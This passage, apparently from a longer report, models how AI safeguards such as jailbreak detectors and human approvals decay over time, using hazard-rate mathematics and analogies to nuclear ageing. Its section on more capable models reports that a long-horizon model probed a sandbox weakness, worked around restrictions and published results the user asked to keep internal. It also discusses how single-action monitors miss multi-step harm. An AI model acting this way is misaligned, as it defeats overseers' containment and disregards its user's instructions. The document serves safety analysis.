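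*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) draws on almost 18,000 coding-agent sessions from open-source developers who agreed to have their work logged. Users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns and objected to its output in another 45.7%, for instance by correcting it or reporting a failure. Over eight months, however, the share of sessions in which the agent wrote virtually all the committed code grew from under 20% to over 50%. Code from these sessions introduced about 3.8 times as many security vulnerabilities per line as code that people wrote themselves. Even a reviewer whose attention stayed constant would therefore miss more flaws, because there would be more of them in the code.

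People who are careful in one kind of checking are also not always careful in another. Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026 for *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026). Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code that agents wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of agent action without a close look. Code review can miss actions such as deleting a file or reading a password, because they may leave no trace in the finished code. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents approved actions this way more often than those who did not, so knowing about the danger doesn't seem to be enough to prevent it. Because Wu and colleagues surveyed developers only once, their results cannot show whether these habits are getting worse.

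### More capable models

A safeguard can also lose effect if it stays the same while the model behind it becomes more capable. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes this in a model that the company built to work on its own for very long periods and was using only internally. Earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they ran into a restriction, but this one often kept trying and sometimes looked for a way around it. In one test, it spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and then posted its results publicly although the user had asked it to keep them on an internal channel.

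A model can get past a safeguard that hasn't weakened by making more attempts. Suppose each attempt to escape a sandbox has an independent 1% chance of success. A model that stops after one attempt gets out 1% of the time, while a model that makes 50 attempts gets out about 39% of the time. The two models differ only in demand rate, since the miss probability per attempt is the same for both. A more capable model may also choose its attempts better, which would raise the miss probability too. OpenAI's account doesn't separate the two effects.

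OpenAI's existing checks also judged only one action at a time, so they could miss a series of steps, taken over hours or days, that each looked acceptable but led to an outcome nobody would have approved. OpenAI paused access to the model and wrote new tests based on the failures. It also trained the model to retain instructions better over long tasks, and added a monitor that tracks the whole task and can stop it. It then restored limited access.

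When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. It had observed no serious circumvention in the several weeks since access resumed. These results are encouraging, but the replay probably overstates how well the safeguards would handle new failures, because OpenAI designed them with the earlier ones in mind. OpenAI published no miss rates for either the old or the new safeguards.

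Monitoring may become harder with later models for another reason. In one of the incidents, the model wrote explicitly in its reasoning that it was working around a security control, which gave anyone who read the reasoning clear evidence. If a later model revealed less of its reasoning, the same monitor would have less evidence and might miss more incidents.

This kind of decay follows the release schedule. The miss probability should not rise while the company keeps the same model and uses it in the same way, but it may jump within a day when a stronger model arrives. A smooth curve over calendar months would describe this poorly, and the old model's past failures would be a poor guide to the size of the next jump.

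### Where the evidence shows decay

The evidence covers very different stretches of time, and only part of it consists of miss rates.

| Safeguard | Clock | Evidence of change | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak detector, never retrained | months | miss rate from 0.2% to 5.5% | decay |
| Jailbreak detector, retrained weekly on its own labels | months | miss rate of 0.3% on average and in the last month | no visible decay |
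| People approving an agent's commands | prompts in a session | miss rate from about 83% to 95% | decay |
| People reviewing agents' code | months | more approvals and fewer comments, code quality unknown | unclear |
| People supervising Claude Code | sessions of experience | more automatic approval and more interruptions | possibly better |
| Safety training within a conversation | turns | OpenAI's statement, without rates | decay |
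| Safety training in long conversations, across versions | months | OpenAI's own tests | improvement |
| Controls on long-running models | model generations | incidents followed by repairs | no time series |

Only one safeguard here, a detector that nobody retrained, had a measured miss rate that rose over months. It missed so little at the start that the decay multiplied the hazard. It is also an unfavourable case, because weekly retraining removed nearly all of the decay in the same data.

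## From a decaying safeguard to a rising hazard

A miss rate alone is not a hazard. A detector that misses 5.5% of dangerous requests does no damage in a month when nobody sends one, and a great deal if a thousand people are trying. The hazard of the rising source is the demand rate multiplied by the miss probability:

h(t) = μ · p(t)

To see why, take a short slice of time Δ. The chance that a dangerous request arrives in it is about μΔ, and the chance that two arrive is small enough to ignore. Each request gets past the detector with probability p(t), so the chance of a missed request in the slice is about μ · p(t) · Δ. Dividing by Δ gives the hazard rate, μ · p(t). The running example's hazards of 0.002 and 0.055 a month were calculated this way.

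Probability theorists call this step thinning. Attempts that arrive at a steady average rate, without influencing one another, form a Poisson process. If the detector independently misses each attempt with probability p(t), the missed attempts also form a Poisson process, with a rate proportional to p(t). *STATS 217 Lecture 7*, a set of university slides, gives a more general result that allows the arrival rate to change too, so the formula h(t) = μ(t) · p(t) also covers varying demand. Reliability engineers model machine failure in the same way. In the "extreme shock model", which *A random shock model with mixed effect* (2014) treats as a special case, shocks occur at random, and each one destroys the machine with probability p(t) or leaves it unharmed.

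Thinning also makes the numbers of missed and blocked requests independent. If the company knew its demand rate exactly, a month with many blocked requests would give it no reason to think that more had got through. In practice the company has to estimate the demand rate, and many blocked requests suggest that the rate is higher than expected.

### When attackers repeat themselves or react

The formula treats every attempt as independent. But a detector usually gives the same prompt the same score each time, so an attacker who pastes a blocked prompt ten times has in effect made one attempt. A company that counted all ten messages as demands would overstate the hazard up to tenfold. If the attacker instead reworded the prompt after each refusal, the formula would understate the hazard.

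The formula with a fixed μ also assumes that attackers don't wait for the safeguard to weaken. Suppose instead that news of the weakening spreads, and attempts rise steadily from one a month to five over the nine months while the miss probability rises linearly between its measured values. The final hazard is then 0.275 a month instead of 0.055, and the probability of at least one missed request in the nine months is 60% instead of 23%.

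The surge raises the chance of at least one missed request only if people learn of the weakness before the first miss. This could happen if, for example, another company uses the same detector and somebody has published a way around it. If people learn of the weakness only from the first successful request to this assistant, the surge comes afterwards, so it increases the number of missed requests but not the chance of at least one.

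*Condition-based maintenance for a system subject to multiple degradation processes* (2024) contains a model that could represent such news. In it, new faults start to develop in a machine at a rate that jumps after each outside shock and then fades exponentially. For the assistant, a shock would be a published bypass and the faults would be attempts to use it, so attempts would come in bursts. For the same average number of misses, bursts make at least one miss somewhat less likely, because more of the misses fall together. If a company knows only the average demand, and that average includes the bursts, it will therefore overstate the chance of a first event by ignoring them.

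Nuclear engineers have long taken into account that ageing can raise both factors in the formula. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Safety Aspects of Nuclear Power Plant Ageing* (1990) gives the example of worn steam generator tubes, which rupture more often, so the emergency systems are needed more often. The pumps in those systems also age and become less likely to work when needed. If demand and miss probability both grow linearly from near zero, the hazard grows with the square of time.

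### Four shapes for the rising hazard

The two measured miss rates determine the hazard at launch and at nine months. Between those points and after nine months, the hazard depends on how the detector loses effectiveness. Four formulas cover the common cases.

| Shape | Hazard rate h(t) | Cumulative hazard H(t) | A process that produces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | a + ct | at + ct²/2 | wordings that the detector misses gain the same share of attempts every month |
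| Exponential | a·exp(bt) | (a/b)(exp(bt) − 1) | people copy wordings that work, so their share grows in proportion to its present size |
| Saturating | μ(1 − s·exp(−δt)) | μt − (μs/δ)(1 − exp(−δt)) | each wording that the detector still catches has the same monthly chance of giving way to one that it misses |
| Weibull | (k/η)(t/η)^(k−1) | (t/η)^k | for k above 1, damage accumulates from zero, or several defences have to fail together |

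In the first two shapes, a is the hazard at launch, 0.002 a month. The linear slope is c = (0.055 − 0.002)/9 = 0.00589 per month squared. The exponential growth rate is b = ln(0.055/0.002)/9 = 0.368 a month, which doubles the hazard every 1.9 months. In the saturating shape, s is the detector's initial effectiveness, 0.998. It must fall to 0.945 in nine months, so δ = ln(0.998/0.945)/9 = 0.0061 a month. Each month, the detector stops catching about 0.6% of the requests it would have caught the month before.

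The Weibull curve cannot fit both points, because its hazard starts at zero for any k above 1. With k = 2, the hazard rises in a straight line from zero, and adding a constant 0.002 gives the linear shape again. The Weibull curve is more useful for safeguards with several layers, whose hazard starts close to zero.

The three fitted curves agree at launch and at nine months, by construction. The table compares them at other ages.

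| Months since training | Linear: hazard, and chance of an event so far | Exponential: hazard, and chance of an event so far | Saturating: hazard, and chance of an event so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.002, 0% | 0.002, 0% | 0.002, 0% |
| 4.5 | 0.029, 7% | 0.010, 2% | 0.029, 7% |
| 9 | 0.055, 23% | 0.055, 13% | 0.055, 23% |
| 12 | 0.073, 36% | 0.166, 36% | 0.072, 36% |
| 18 | 0.108, 63% | 1 (capped), 98% | 0.105, 63% |

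Halfway through the nine months, the exponential hazard is only about a third of the other two, because most of its growth comes late. By month nine it has produced a 13% chance of a missed request, compared with 23% for the other shapes. The constant source has produced a 16% chance, so the choice of curve alone determines which source has the higher cumulative risk at that point. All three curves happen to reach a cumulative 36% after a year, although the exponential hazard is by then more than twice the others. Comparing them only at that date would wrongly suggest that the shape hardly matters.

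After 16.9 months the exponential formula gives an impossible miss probability, above 100%. The hazard can never exceed the demand rate, so the table caps it at 1. Growth would slow well before that, because copying has less effect once most attackers already use wordings that work, so the exponential curve describes only an early phase.

The linear and saturating curves are almost identical over these 18 months. They separate only when the detector has lost much of its effect. On these numbers, the saturating curve reaches a 50% miss rate after about nine and a half years, and the linear one after seven. Nine months of data is not enough to tell whether the miss rate would climb towards 100%. A detector might always recognise some crude attacks, in which case the ceiling would be lower.

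There is some evidence against the exponential curve for this detector. The curve implies an average miss rate of 1.6% over the nine months, which is outside the margin around the 4.2% average in Piet and colleagues' repeated test. But that average came from separate training runs, so the comparison is inconclusive.

Decay may also begin late. IAEA allows for this with a threshold, before which age adds nothing to the failure rate. If the detector's miss rate stayed at its initial 0.2% for six months and then rose linearly to 5.5% over the last three, the chance of a missed request over the nine months would be only 9%. A measurement in the middle of the period would distinguish this case from steady decay, but a more precise measurement at month nine would not.

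### A safeguard that fails all at once

Some safeguards fail all at once. A software update might disconnect the detector from the assistant without causing an error message, and every later request would go through unscreened. Suppose that the detector stops every dangerous attempt until it fails, that it fails at a constant rate φ, and that nobody notices when it does. A harmful event then occurs only if the detector fails and a dangerous attempt follows.

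There are two ways to reach time t without an event. The detector may still be working, which has probability exp(−φt), or it may have failed at some earlier time u with no attempt since:

S(t) = exp(−φt) + ∫₀ᵗ φ exp(−φu) exp(−μ(t − u)) du = [μ exp(−φt) − φ exp(−μt)] / (μ − φ)

Dividing the rate at which this survival probability falls by the probability itself gives the hazard:

h(t) = φμ [exp(−φt) − exp(−μt)] / [μ exp(−φt) − φ exp(−μt)]

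These formulas hold when φ and μ differ. If they are equal, the hazard is μ²t/(1 + μt). In either case, the hazard starts at zero and grows at first like φμt, much as it would if the safeguard decayed linearly. It then levels off at the smaller of φ and μ. For example, if failures are rarer than attempts, the exp(−μt) terms die away first and the hazard settles at φ.

With one attempt a month, the hazard is limited by how fast detectors fail. Assistants with a failed detector soon have their first event and, like the fragile deployments earlier, no longer count towards the hazard, so nearly all those still without an event have working detectors. The hazard therefore does not always settle at μ, even though after a long enough time a detector has almost certainly failed and every attempt then succeeds.

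A given assistant is much less likely to have at least one event if detectors fail suddenly than if they decay gradually, even when the average miss rate is the same. Suppose the detectors of 1,000 assistants fail suddenly at a rate of φ = 0.0063 a month, so that 5.5% have failed after nine months. The average miss rate is then 5.5%, the same as in a group where every detector's miss rate has risen gradually from 0% to 5.5% along the saturating curve. If nobody repairs anything, the average number of missed requests over the nine months is also the same, about 250. With gradual decay, these are spread over about 221 assistants, so the chance that a given assistant has at least one event is 22%. With sudden failure, they are concentrated in about 49 assistants, because each broken detector lets through one request after another, and the chance is 5%.

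The hazards differ even more. At nine months, the hazard is 0.055 a month and still rising with gradual decay, but with sudden failure it has levelled off at its maximum of about 0.0063, less than a third of the constant source's 0.02.

Multiplying the demand rate by the group's average miss rate would therefore overstate the sudden-failure hazard almost ninefold. If there were only one attempt every hundred months, the error at nine months would be about 4%, since few broken detectors would have faced an attempt by then. IEC 61508, the standard for electronic safety systems, accounts for demand rate by using the probability of failure on demand for systems called upon no more than once a year, and the frequency of dangerous failures for those called upon more often. *Demand rate and risk reduction for safety instrumented systems* finds this division somewhat arbitrary and derives an approximation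 that depends on the demand rate, assuming that each demand also tests the system. In *Safety Instrumented Systems operated in the Intermediate Demand Mode*, Eisinger, Oliveira and colleagues (2015) found that, in a two-channel example, the usual failure-on-demand formulas become far too pessimistic as demands grow more frequent.

A company's 5.5% could come from one detector that misses a few requests or from many detectors, a few of which miss everything. The average over the whole group is the same in both cases, but the company can find out which it has by sending a batch of test requests to each detector. The running example has a single detector that still caught most of the jailbreaks in its last month, so h(t) = μ · p(t) is the right formula for it.

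### Several layers of defence

A company can put further safeguards behind the detector, such as a second model that reads the assistant's answers before the user sees them. If a dangerous request has to get past n layers, and the layers miss requests independently of one another, their miss probabilities multiply. Suppose each one grows in a straight line from zero, as cᵢt for layer i. The hazard is then

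h(t) = μ · c₁c₂⋯cₙ · tⁿ

and the cumulative hazard grows as tⁿ⁺¹, which is a Weibull curve with k = n + 1. This holds only while each miss probability is below 1.

If each layer reaches a miss rate of 5.5% after nine months, two layers miss 0.3% of requests and three miss 0.017%. A second layer cuts the chance of an event over the nine months from 22% to 0.9%. But adding layers also makes the hazard rise faster in relative terms. When the age of the safeguards doubles, the hazard doubles with one layer, quadruples with two and grows eightfold with three. A long initial period without an event is therefore weaker evidence about the future than it would be with one layer.

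All of this depends on the layers missing different requests. Buying them from different suppliers does not guarantee that, since both suppliers may have trained on the same old jailbreaks. If every new wording that defeats the first layer also defeats the second, the joint miss probability equals that of the first layer alone, and the hazard again grows as t.

Even a small overlap between the layers' misses removes much of the benefit of having two. Suppose a tenth of each layer's misses are wordings that defeat both, and the rest are independent. After nine months the two layers jointly miss about 0.8% of requests instead of 0.3%, and the chance of an event over the period is 3.2% instead of 0.9%. The overlap matters most early on, when independent double misses are still extremely rare. After one month, it accounts for about 95% of the joint misses, so the hazard at this stage grows almost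 in a straight line even though there are two layers.

Layers can weaken at the same pace without losing their benefit, as long as they miss different requests at any given age. A shared cause of decay is harmful when it makes them miss the same requests. The IAEA has a similar concern about nuclear power plants, which rely on duplicate components. Ageing may weaken all the duplicates in ways that routine tests do not reveal, and the heat or pressure of an accident may then break them together. Similarly, a new type of jailbreak could defeat all of an AI company's layers at once, even after each layer had done well in months of tests with older prompts. A layer that works on a different principle, such as the monitor that ignores a prompt's wording, is more likely to avoid this than a second detector of the same kind.

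### Fitted curves in nuclear ageing studies

Nuclear engineers began fitting these shapes to real equipment when the first generation of power plants grew old. An IAEA guide used the linear one, which adds a × t to a constant failure rate, where t is the component's age. For emergency diesel generators, US failure records gave a = 0.065 per year squared, so ten years of ageing would add 0.65 failures a year. The linear model suits steady wear, and it appealed to engineers mainly because they could fit it to crude records that did not give each component's age at failure. About ten statistical tests had generally found the model consistent with the data. This is modest support, because sparse data fit many curves, but the guide required accuracy only within an order of magnitude.

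Wolford, Atwood and Roesener (1992), in *Aging Data Analysis and Risk Assessment*, compared the linear, exponential and Weibull shapes on ten years of maintenance records from the backup water-supply system at two reactor units. The choice of shape never had much effect on the fit. The three curves gave very similar failure rates within the observed years and for a short time beyond them, and would diverge only if extended far into the future. In the running example, the exponential and linear curves also agree at both measured points and diverge afterwards, giving hazards of 0.166 and 0.073 only three months later. They diverge much sooner than the reactor curves because the detector's hazard grew more than 27-fold during measurement.

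The shapes did differ in how well they represented uncertainty. Wolford and colleagues found the exponential best and the linear worst, even unusable in some respects. They had written the linear hazard as λ₀(1 + βt), and the best estimate of β was often infinite, which means that the best-fitting line starts from zero. The same problem could easily arise with the detector, because its initial miss rate is based on roughly one missed prompt. Writing the line as a + ct avoids an infinite slope but doesn't make the initial rate more certain.

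They thus recommended the exponential partly for statistical convenience, and their recommendation is not evidence that hazards grow exponentially. They also warned against using any of the three curves for distant forecasts. The records reflected the maintenance and replacement practices of those ten years, and the curves included the effects of those practices without modelling them.

One set of valve records also shows how the Poisson assumption can fail. The failures came in clusters, which made it doubtful that they were independent. Wolford and colleagues asked the plant's staff about them and reclassified them all as non-failures. Clusters of missed requests would deserve the same inquiry, since they might come from one persistent attacker or a broken detector.

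A more basic objection is that a curve fitted to failures leaves out whatever causes them. Smith, Shah and colleagues (2001), in *Incorporating Aging Effects into Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, studied pipes whose walls grow thinner as flowing water dissolves their protective oxide layer. They concluded that modelling such failures with a failure-rate curve, for instance a linear one, "was incomplete". Their alternative uses the water's speed, temperature and chemistry, the steel's composition and the pipe's shape to calculate how fast the wall thins. A pipe fails when the pressure exceeds what the remaining wall can bear. Even if the wall thins at a constant rate, the failure rate need not rise linearly, because a thick wall can lose some material and still withstand the pressure.

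Such a model can predict what would happen if the operator changed the water chemistry, which a fitted curve cannot. However, Smith and colleagues had to add a correction factor for errors in the corrosion formula, and the foreword to their report recommends saving the method for the most important components because it takes so much work. They applied it to two sections of piping in a feasibility study, and cautioned that the study did not measure the real risk from corrosion. The study supports the criticism that fitted curves omit the mechanism, but it doesn't show that such curves forecast badly in the short term. EPRI, the US electricity industry's research institute, used both approaches in an ageing study. For active components such as pumps, its researchers multiplied the historical failure rate by a calculated factor. For passive components such as pipes, they predicted that failure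 would occur when a physical quantity reached a threshold.

For the detector, the counterpart of wall thickness would be the similarity between current attacks and those in its training data. A company could measure this every month, along with how quickly new wordings appear and how the miss rate depends on similarity. It could then estimate how a new kind of attack or a different retraining schedule would change the hazard. The fitted values of c, b and δ include none of these measurements. They describe one detector that nobody retrained, facing the jailbreaks of 2023, and would need refitting if the detector or the attacks changed.

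## Whether and when the two risks cross

After nine months, the hazard of a missed request is 0.055 a month, while the hazard of a leak is still 0.02. A missed request is then more likely than a leak in the coming month, but a leak may still be more likely to have happened already. The monthly hazards and the cumulative risks cross at different times.

The hazard crossover, t_h, is the time at which the rising hazard rate equals the constant one:

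h(t_h) = λ

The cumulative crossover, T*, is the later time at which the two cumulative hazards are equal:

H(T*) = λT*

The chance of at least one event depends only on the cumulative hazard, so at T* the two sources are equally likely to have produced an event.

### Why the cumulative crossover comes later

Suppose the hazard from the detector's missed requests rises linearly through the two measured points. It reaches the leak's constant hazard of 0.02 a month at t_h, after 3.1 months. By then the leak's cumulative hazard is 0.061 and that of missed requests is 0.034, because the leak's hazard has been higher until then. The gap of 0.027 then shrinks, and closes after another 3.1 months, so T* is 6.1 months. Between t_h and T*, missed requests have the higher current hazard, but a leak is more likely to have already happened. At 4.5 months, for example, the hazard of missed requests is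 about 40% above the leak's, but the chance that one has happened is 6.6%, compared with 8.6% for a leak.

Demographers face the same problem when one population has lower death rates in youth and higher ones in old age. Sauerberg (2026), in *The Wasserstein Distance for Mortality Comparisons*, tracks the difference between two cumulative hazards. This difference is zero at birth, and the survival curves cross only if it returns to zero and changes sign. The death rates must first cross, and the excess deaths afterwards must outweigh the earlier advantage. Survival curves therefore cross less often than death rates do, and later. They never cross if one death rate is a fixed multiple of the other. For the chat assistant, that would mean a detector that doesn't decay.

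Cumulative risks can cross long after the hazards do. Henderson, Nam and Feng (2021), in *Nonparametric Analysis of Delayed Treatment Effects using Single-Crossing Constraints*, reconstructed data from a lung cancer trial that compared two immunotherapy drugs with chemotherapy. Patients on immunotherapy died at a higher rate at first. The estimated hazards crossed at 2.4 months, but the survival curves crossed only at 7.4 months, by which time about 27% of the patients in each group had died. The 7.4-month estimate is imprecise, with a 95% interval from 4.2 to 23.8 months.

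The length of the delay depends on how large the early gap was and how quickly the later one offsets it. *A Comparison of Statistical Methods for Time‐To‐Event Analyses in Randomized Controlled Trials* describes simulated trials in which the control group has a constant hazard and the treatment group's hazard starts above it, then drops below it. The detector's hazard does the reverse, but the arithmetic is the same. In two of the trials, the drop comes after two months. In one, the treatment hazard is 1.5 times the control hazard before the drop and 0.64 times after it, and the cumulative hazards are equal at 4.8 months. In the other, the multiples are 3 and 0.43, and the cumulative hazards are equal at 9.0 months.

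A single statistic for the whole period can hide a crossing. *Statistical Inference Methods for Two Crossing Survival Curves* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2015) cites a review of 175 survival studies, 47% of which had crossing survival curves. In 70% of those, researchers still used the log-rank test, the standard test for comparing two groups. It sums the differences in hazard over time, so early differences cancel later ones of the opposite sign. A company that applied such a test to records ending near T* could conclude that its two risks were alike, even though one had been rising relative to the other throughout.

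### When both crossovers exist

Suppose the rising hazard starts below λ and never falls. Both crossovers then exist if and only if it eventually exceeds λ. (A hazard that climbs exactly to λ and stays there doesn't count as crossing.)

The proof uses the constant source's lead, λt − H(t), which changes at the rate λ − h(t). The lead grows at first because h starts below λ. If h never exceeds λ, the lead never shrinks, so it cannot return to zero. If h exceeds λ by some ε > 0 at time t₁, it stays at least ε above λ from then on because h never falls. The lead is at most λt₁ at t₁ and then shrinks by at least ε per month, so it reaches zero no later than λt₁/ε months after t₁. It keeps falling after it reaches zero because h remains above λ, so there is only one T*.

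The wait can be very long if ε is small. Suppose the detector's hazard follows the linear curve but stops rising at 0.025 a month, perhaps because only a few kinds of wording get through. The hazards still cross at 3.1 months, but T* rises from 6.1 to 9.0 months. If the hazard stops rising at 0.021, T* is about 31 months. If it stops at 0.0195, neither crossover happens.

The condition that the hazard never falls matters here. *A Maximum Weighted Logrank Test in Detecting Crossing Hazards* (2021) includes a case in which one group's hazard starts above the other's and later drops below it, yet that group's survival is worse throughout because the later advantage never makes up for the early losses. Once a rising hazard passes a constant one, its cumulative risk eventually becomes higher too, because the monthly excess cannot shrink.

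T* can be unique even if the hazard sometimes dips. At T*, the average hazard so far, H(t)/t, equals λ, so it is enough that this average never falls. *On testing More IFRA Ordering-II* (2015) defines lifetimes with this property as the "increasing failure rate average" class. A more general theorem in *On Some Generalized Orderings* (2014) implies that, for this class, H(t) − λt changes sign at most once, from minus to plus. If the hazard itself never falls, the cumulative hazard is convex (it curves upward). *Iterated failure rate monotonicity and ordering relations within Gamma and Weibull distributions* (2017) proves that a convex curve crosses a straight line at most twice. Here they already meet at time zero, so they can cross at most once after that.

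For the detector on the linear curve, the average hazard over nine months is 0.0285 a month. If the company then made a partial repair that cut the hazard from 0.055 to 0.03, the average would keep rising, because 0.03 is still above 0.0285. So the repair would not produce a second cumulative crossover.

### Crossing within a fixed horizon

A crossover that exists in principle may come too late to matter, for example if the company plans to withdraw the assistant after a year. Over a horizon L, the rising source overtakes the constant one only if its average hazard exceeds λ:

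H(L)/L > λ

The rising hazard produces the higher cumulative risk only when its average over the horizon exceeds λ. After six months the linear curve has reached 0.037 a month, nearly twice the leak's hazard, but its average is 0.0197, so the leak is still very slightly the more likely event over that period. Over nine months, the average is above 0.02 on the linear curve but only 0.016 on the exponential one, which is why the choice of curve decided which source had the higher cumulative risk at month nine.

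The measured endpoints can sometimes show whether the cumulative risks cross, even without a full curve. A hazard that curves upward has an average no higher than the midpoint of its first and last values, here (0.002 + 0.055)/2 = 0.0285 a month. If the leak's hazard were 0.04 instead of 0.02, no upward-curving path between the two measurements could produce a cumulative crossover within nine months, although a hazard that rose sharply early and then levelled off still could.

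### Conditions and equations for each shape

The existence condition applies directly to the four shapes from different patterns of decay and to the safeguard that fails all at once. In every row of the table, the rising source starts below λ.

| Shape | Crosses if | t_h | T*, or the equation it solves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | always | (λ − a)/c | 2(λ − a)/c |
| Exponential | always | ln(λ/a)/b | (exp(bT) − 1)/(bT) = λ/a |
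| Saturating | μ > λ | ln(μs/(μ − λ))/δ | (μs/δ)(1 − exp(−δT)) = (μ − λ)T |
| Weibull, k above 1 | always | η(λη/k)^(1/(k−1)) | η(λη)^(1/(k−1)) |
| Sudden failure, μ ≠ φ | μ > λ and φ > λ | ln[φ(μ − λ)/(μ(φ − λ))]/(μ − φ) | μ·exp(−φT) − φ·exp(−μT) = (μ − φ)exp(−λT) |

Each t_h comes from setting h(t) equal to λ, and each T* from setting H(T) equal to λT. The T* equations for the exponential, saturating and sudden-failure shapes need a numerical solution. T = 0 also satisfies the saturating and sudden-failure equations, so a solver has to search for the positive root.

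The "always" in the table follows from the formulas, not from evidence about detectors. A linear or exponential hazard, or a Weibull hazard with k above 1, grows without limit, so it eventually overtakes any constant. Choosing one of these shapes therefore assumes that the risks will cross. A real hazard cannot exceed the demand rate, but the formulas don't include that limit. If the leak's hazard were 1.5 a month, the linear formula would put t_h at about 21 years, when the detector would have to miss 150% of the attempts.

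The two risks can therefore cross only if the miss probability rises above λ/μ, which is 2% in the running example. Piet and colleagues measured 5.5%, which is already above that threshold, so given the assumed λ and μ, the hazard crossover doesn't depend on extrapolation. With only 0.3 attempts a month, the threshold would be 6.7%. The miss probability was still below that at the end of the test, so whether the risks crossed would depend on how the detector decayed afterwards.

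The saturating shape stays within the limit, but meeting its condition for a crossing doesn't guarantee one within a useful period. If the demand rate is 0.025 attempts a month, only slightly above the leak's 0.02, the detector has to lose about 80% of its effect before the hazards cross. At the fitted rate of decay, the hazards cross 22 years after the start, and the cumulative risks cross 68 years after the start.

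The sudden-failure hazard levels off at the smaller of φ and μ, a limit also given in Iyer's lecture slides (2013). The hazard is strictly increasing for any values of the two rates, according to teaching notes from Technion. So if either rate is below λ, the rising hazard never reaches the constant one.

In the earlier comparison of 1,000 assistants, detectors failed suddenly at a rate of 0.0063 a month, well below the leak's rate of 0.02, so the leak would always remain more likely. With gradual decay and the same average miss rate, the cumulative hazard of a missed request would overtake the leak's after about six and a half months. If detectors failed suddenly at a rate of 0.03 a month, the hazards would cross at 1.1 months and the cumulative hazards at 2.9.

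*Crossing points in survival analysis sensitively depend on system conditions* (McAndrew, Redfors and colleagues, 2018) gives an equation for the time at which any two Weibull survival curves meet. The Weibull formula for T* is the special case in which one shape parameter is 1, which makes the corresponding hazard constant. The equation has no solution if the two shapes are equal, because the hazards are then proportional.

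This formula gives the effect of adding layers of defence. As before, the layers miss requests independently, and each one's miss rate rises from zero to 5.5% in nine months.

| Layers | Shape k | t_h, months | T*, months | T*/t_h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3.3 | 6.5 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 3 | 23.1 | 40.1 | 1.73 |
| 3 | 4 | 44.4 | 70.5 | 1.59 |

A second layer delays the cumulative crossover by almost three years. These dates are optimistic because they assume that each layer's decay stays linear far beyond the nine months of measurement and that the layers never start to miss the same requests. The ratio in the last column falls because the hazard rises more and more steeply, so after it passes λ, the cumulative risk catches up in a smaller share of the time already elapsed.

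### The factor of two

For linear growth, T* is exactly twice t_h. The constant source's lead at t_h is the area of a triangle with height λ − a and base t_h. After t_h, the rising source's excess hazard forms a second triangle with the same slope, and the two areas are equal when its base is also t_h, at time 2·t_h. Algebraically, solving aT + cT²/2 = λT gives T* = 2(λ − a)/c, which is twice t_h = (λ − a)/c.

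When the growth is not linear, the tangent to the hazard curve at t_h gives a bound. The tangent is a straight line that equals λ at t_h, so it lies as far below λ before t_h as it lies above λ after it. Its average between 0 and 2·t_h is therefore exactly λ. If the hazard curves upward, it lies on or above its tangent everywhere, so its average over that period is at least λ. The rising source has then caught up by 2·t_h at the latest:

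hazard curves upward: T* ≤ 2·t_h

If the hazard flattens as it rises, it lies on or below the tangent. Its average up to 2·t_h is at most λ, so the rising source cannot have overtaken by then:

hazard flattens: T* ≥ 2·t_h

The hazard curve has to keep bending the same way from launch until 2·t_h. An S-shaped hazard, which steepens and then levels off, may satisfy either inequality. The hazard could easily take this shape if attackers rapidly copied a successful wording until most of them were using it.

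For a Weibull hazard, dividing the two formulas in the table gives a ratio that depends only on the shape parameter:

T*/t_h = k^(1/(k−1))

This ratio is 2.25 for k = 1.5, where the hazard rises more and more slowly, 2 for k = 2, where it rises in a straight line, and 1.73 for k = 3. It approaches e, about 2.72, as k falls towards 1, and 1 as k grows. The same ratio follows from a formula in *One-sample survival tests in the presence of non-proportional hazards* (2025) for the time at which two hazard rates cross when one cumulative hazard is a power of the other. The paper covers treatments that harm patients at first and help them later.

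The upper limit of e on the ratio T*/t_h holds only for the Weibull. In the earlier case of a hazard that stopped rising at 0.021 a month, T* was ten times t_h. The ratio also has no fixed lower limit above 1 for hazards that curve upward. In the earlier example of a detector that holds steady for six months and then decays, the hazards cross at 7.0 months and the cumulative hazards at 10.7, a ratio of 1.5. A longer steady period followed by a steeper rise would bring the ratio closer to 1.

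A company that learns from testing its detector that the two hazards are now equal can use the bounds to estimate the time left before the cumulative risks cross. If the miss rate has been accelerating and continues to, the remaining time is at most the detector's present age. If decay has been slowing, the remaining time is at least that long.

### The running example

The table gives both crossovers in months for three values of the leak's hazard. The detector's hazard is the same in all of them.

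| Leak hazard λ, per month | Linear: t_h | Linear: T* | Saturating: t_h | Saturating: T* | Exponential: t_h | Exponential: T* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.4 | 2.7 | 1.3 | 2.7 | 4.4 | 7.2 |
| 0.02 | 3.1 | 6.1 | 3.0 | 6.0 | 6.3 | 9.8 |
| 0.04 | 6.5 | 12.9 | 6.4 | 12.9 | 8.1 | 12.3 |

The saturating hazard flattens only slightly at these ages, so its T* is between 2.00 and 2.02 times its t_h. The exponential curve bends upward throughout, and its ratio of T* to t_h falls from 1.65 to 1.51 as λ rises.

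With the leak at 0.02 a month, the cumulative risks cross after about six months on the linear curve and after nearly ten on the exponential one. The detector tests ended at nine months, so the linear date falls within the measured period, but the exponential date is an extrapolation, as are all the T* values for λ = 0.04.

Doubling the leak's hazard slightly more than doubles both linear dates, because they are proportional to λ − a rather than λ. On the exponential curve, each doubling of the leak's hazard adds 1.9 months to t_h, because the detector's hazard doubles in that time, and about 2.5 months to T*. The linear dates start out earlier than the exponential ones but increase faster. At λ = 0.04, the exponential T* is already slightly earlier than the linear one.

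Between those cases, at λ of about 0.037 a month, T* is about 12 months for all three curves because their cumulative hazards happen to be equal at that age. The hazard crossovers still differ, at about 6 months for the linear and saturating curves and 7.9 months for the exponential one.

Henderson and colleagues also report the proportion of patients who survive until the curves cross, which is useful to know here too. If the leak hazard is 0.02 a month and the safeguard decays linearly, each source has an 11% chance of having caused an event by T*. If the leak hazard is 0.04, the chance is 40%, so a company with many deployments would have had leaks in two fifths of them by the time missed requests become the likelier event.

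### Growing use

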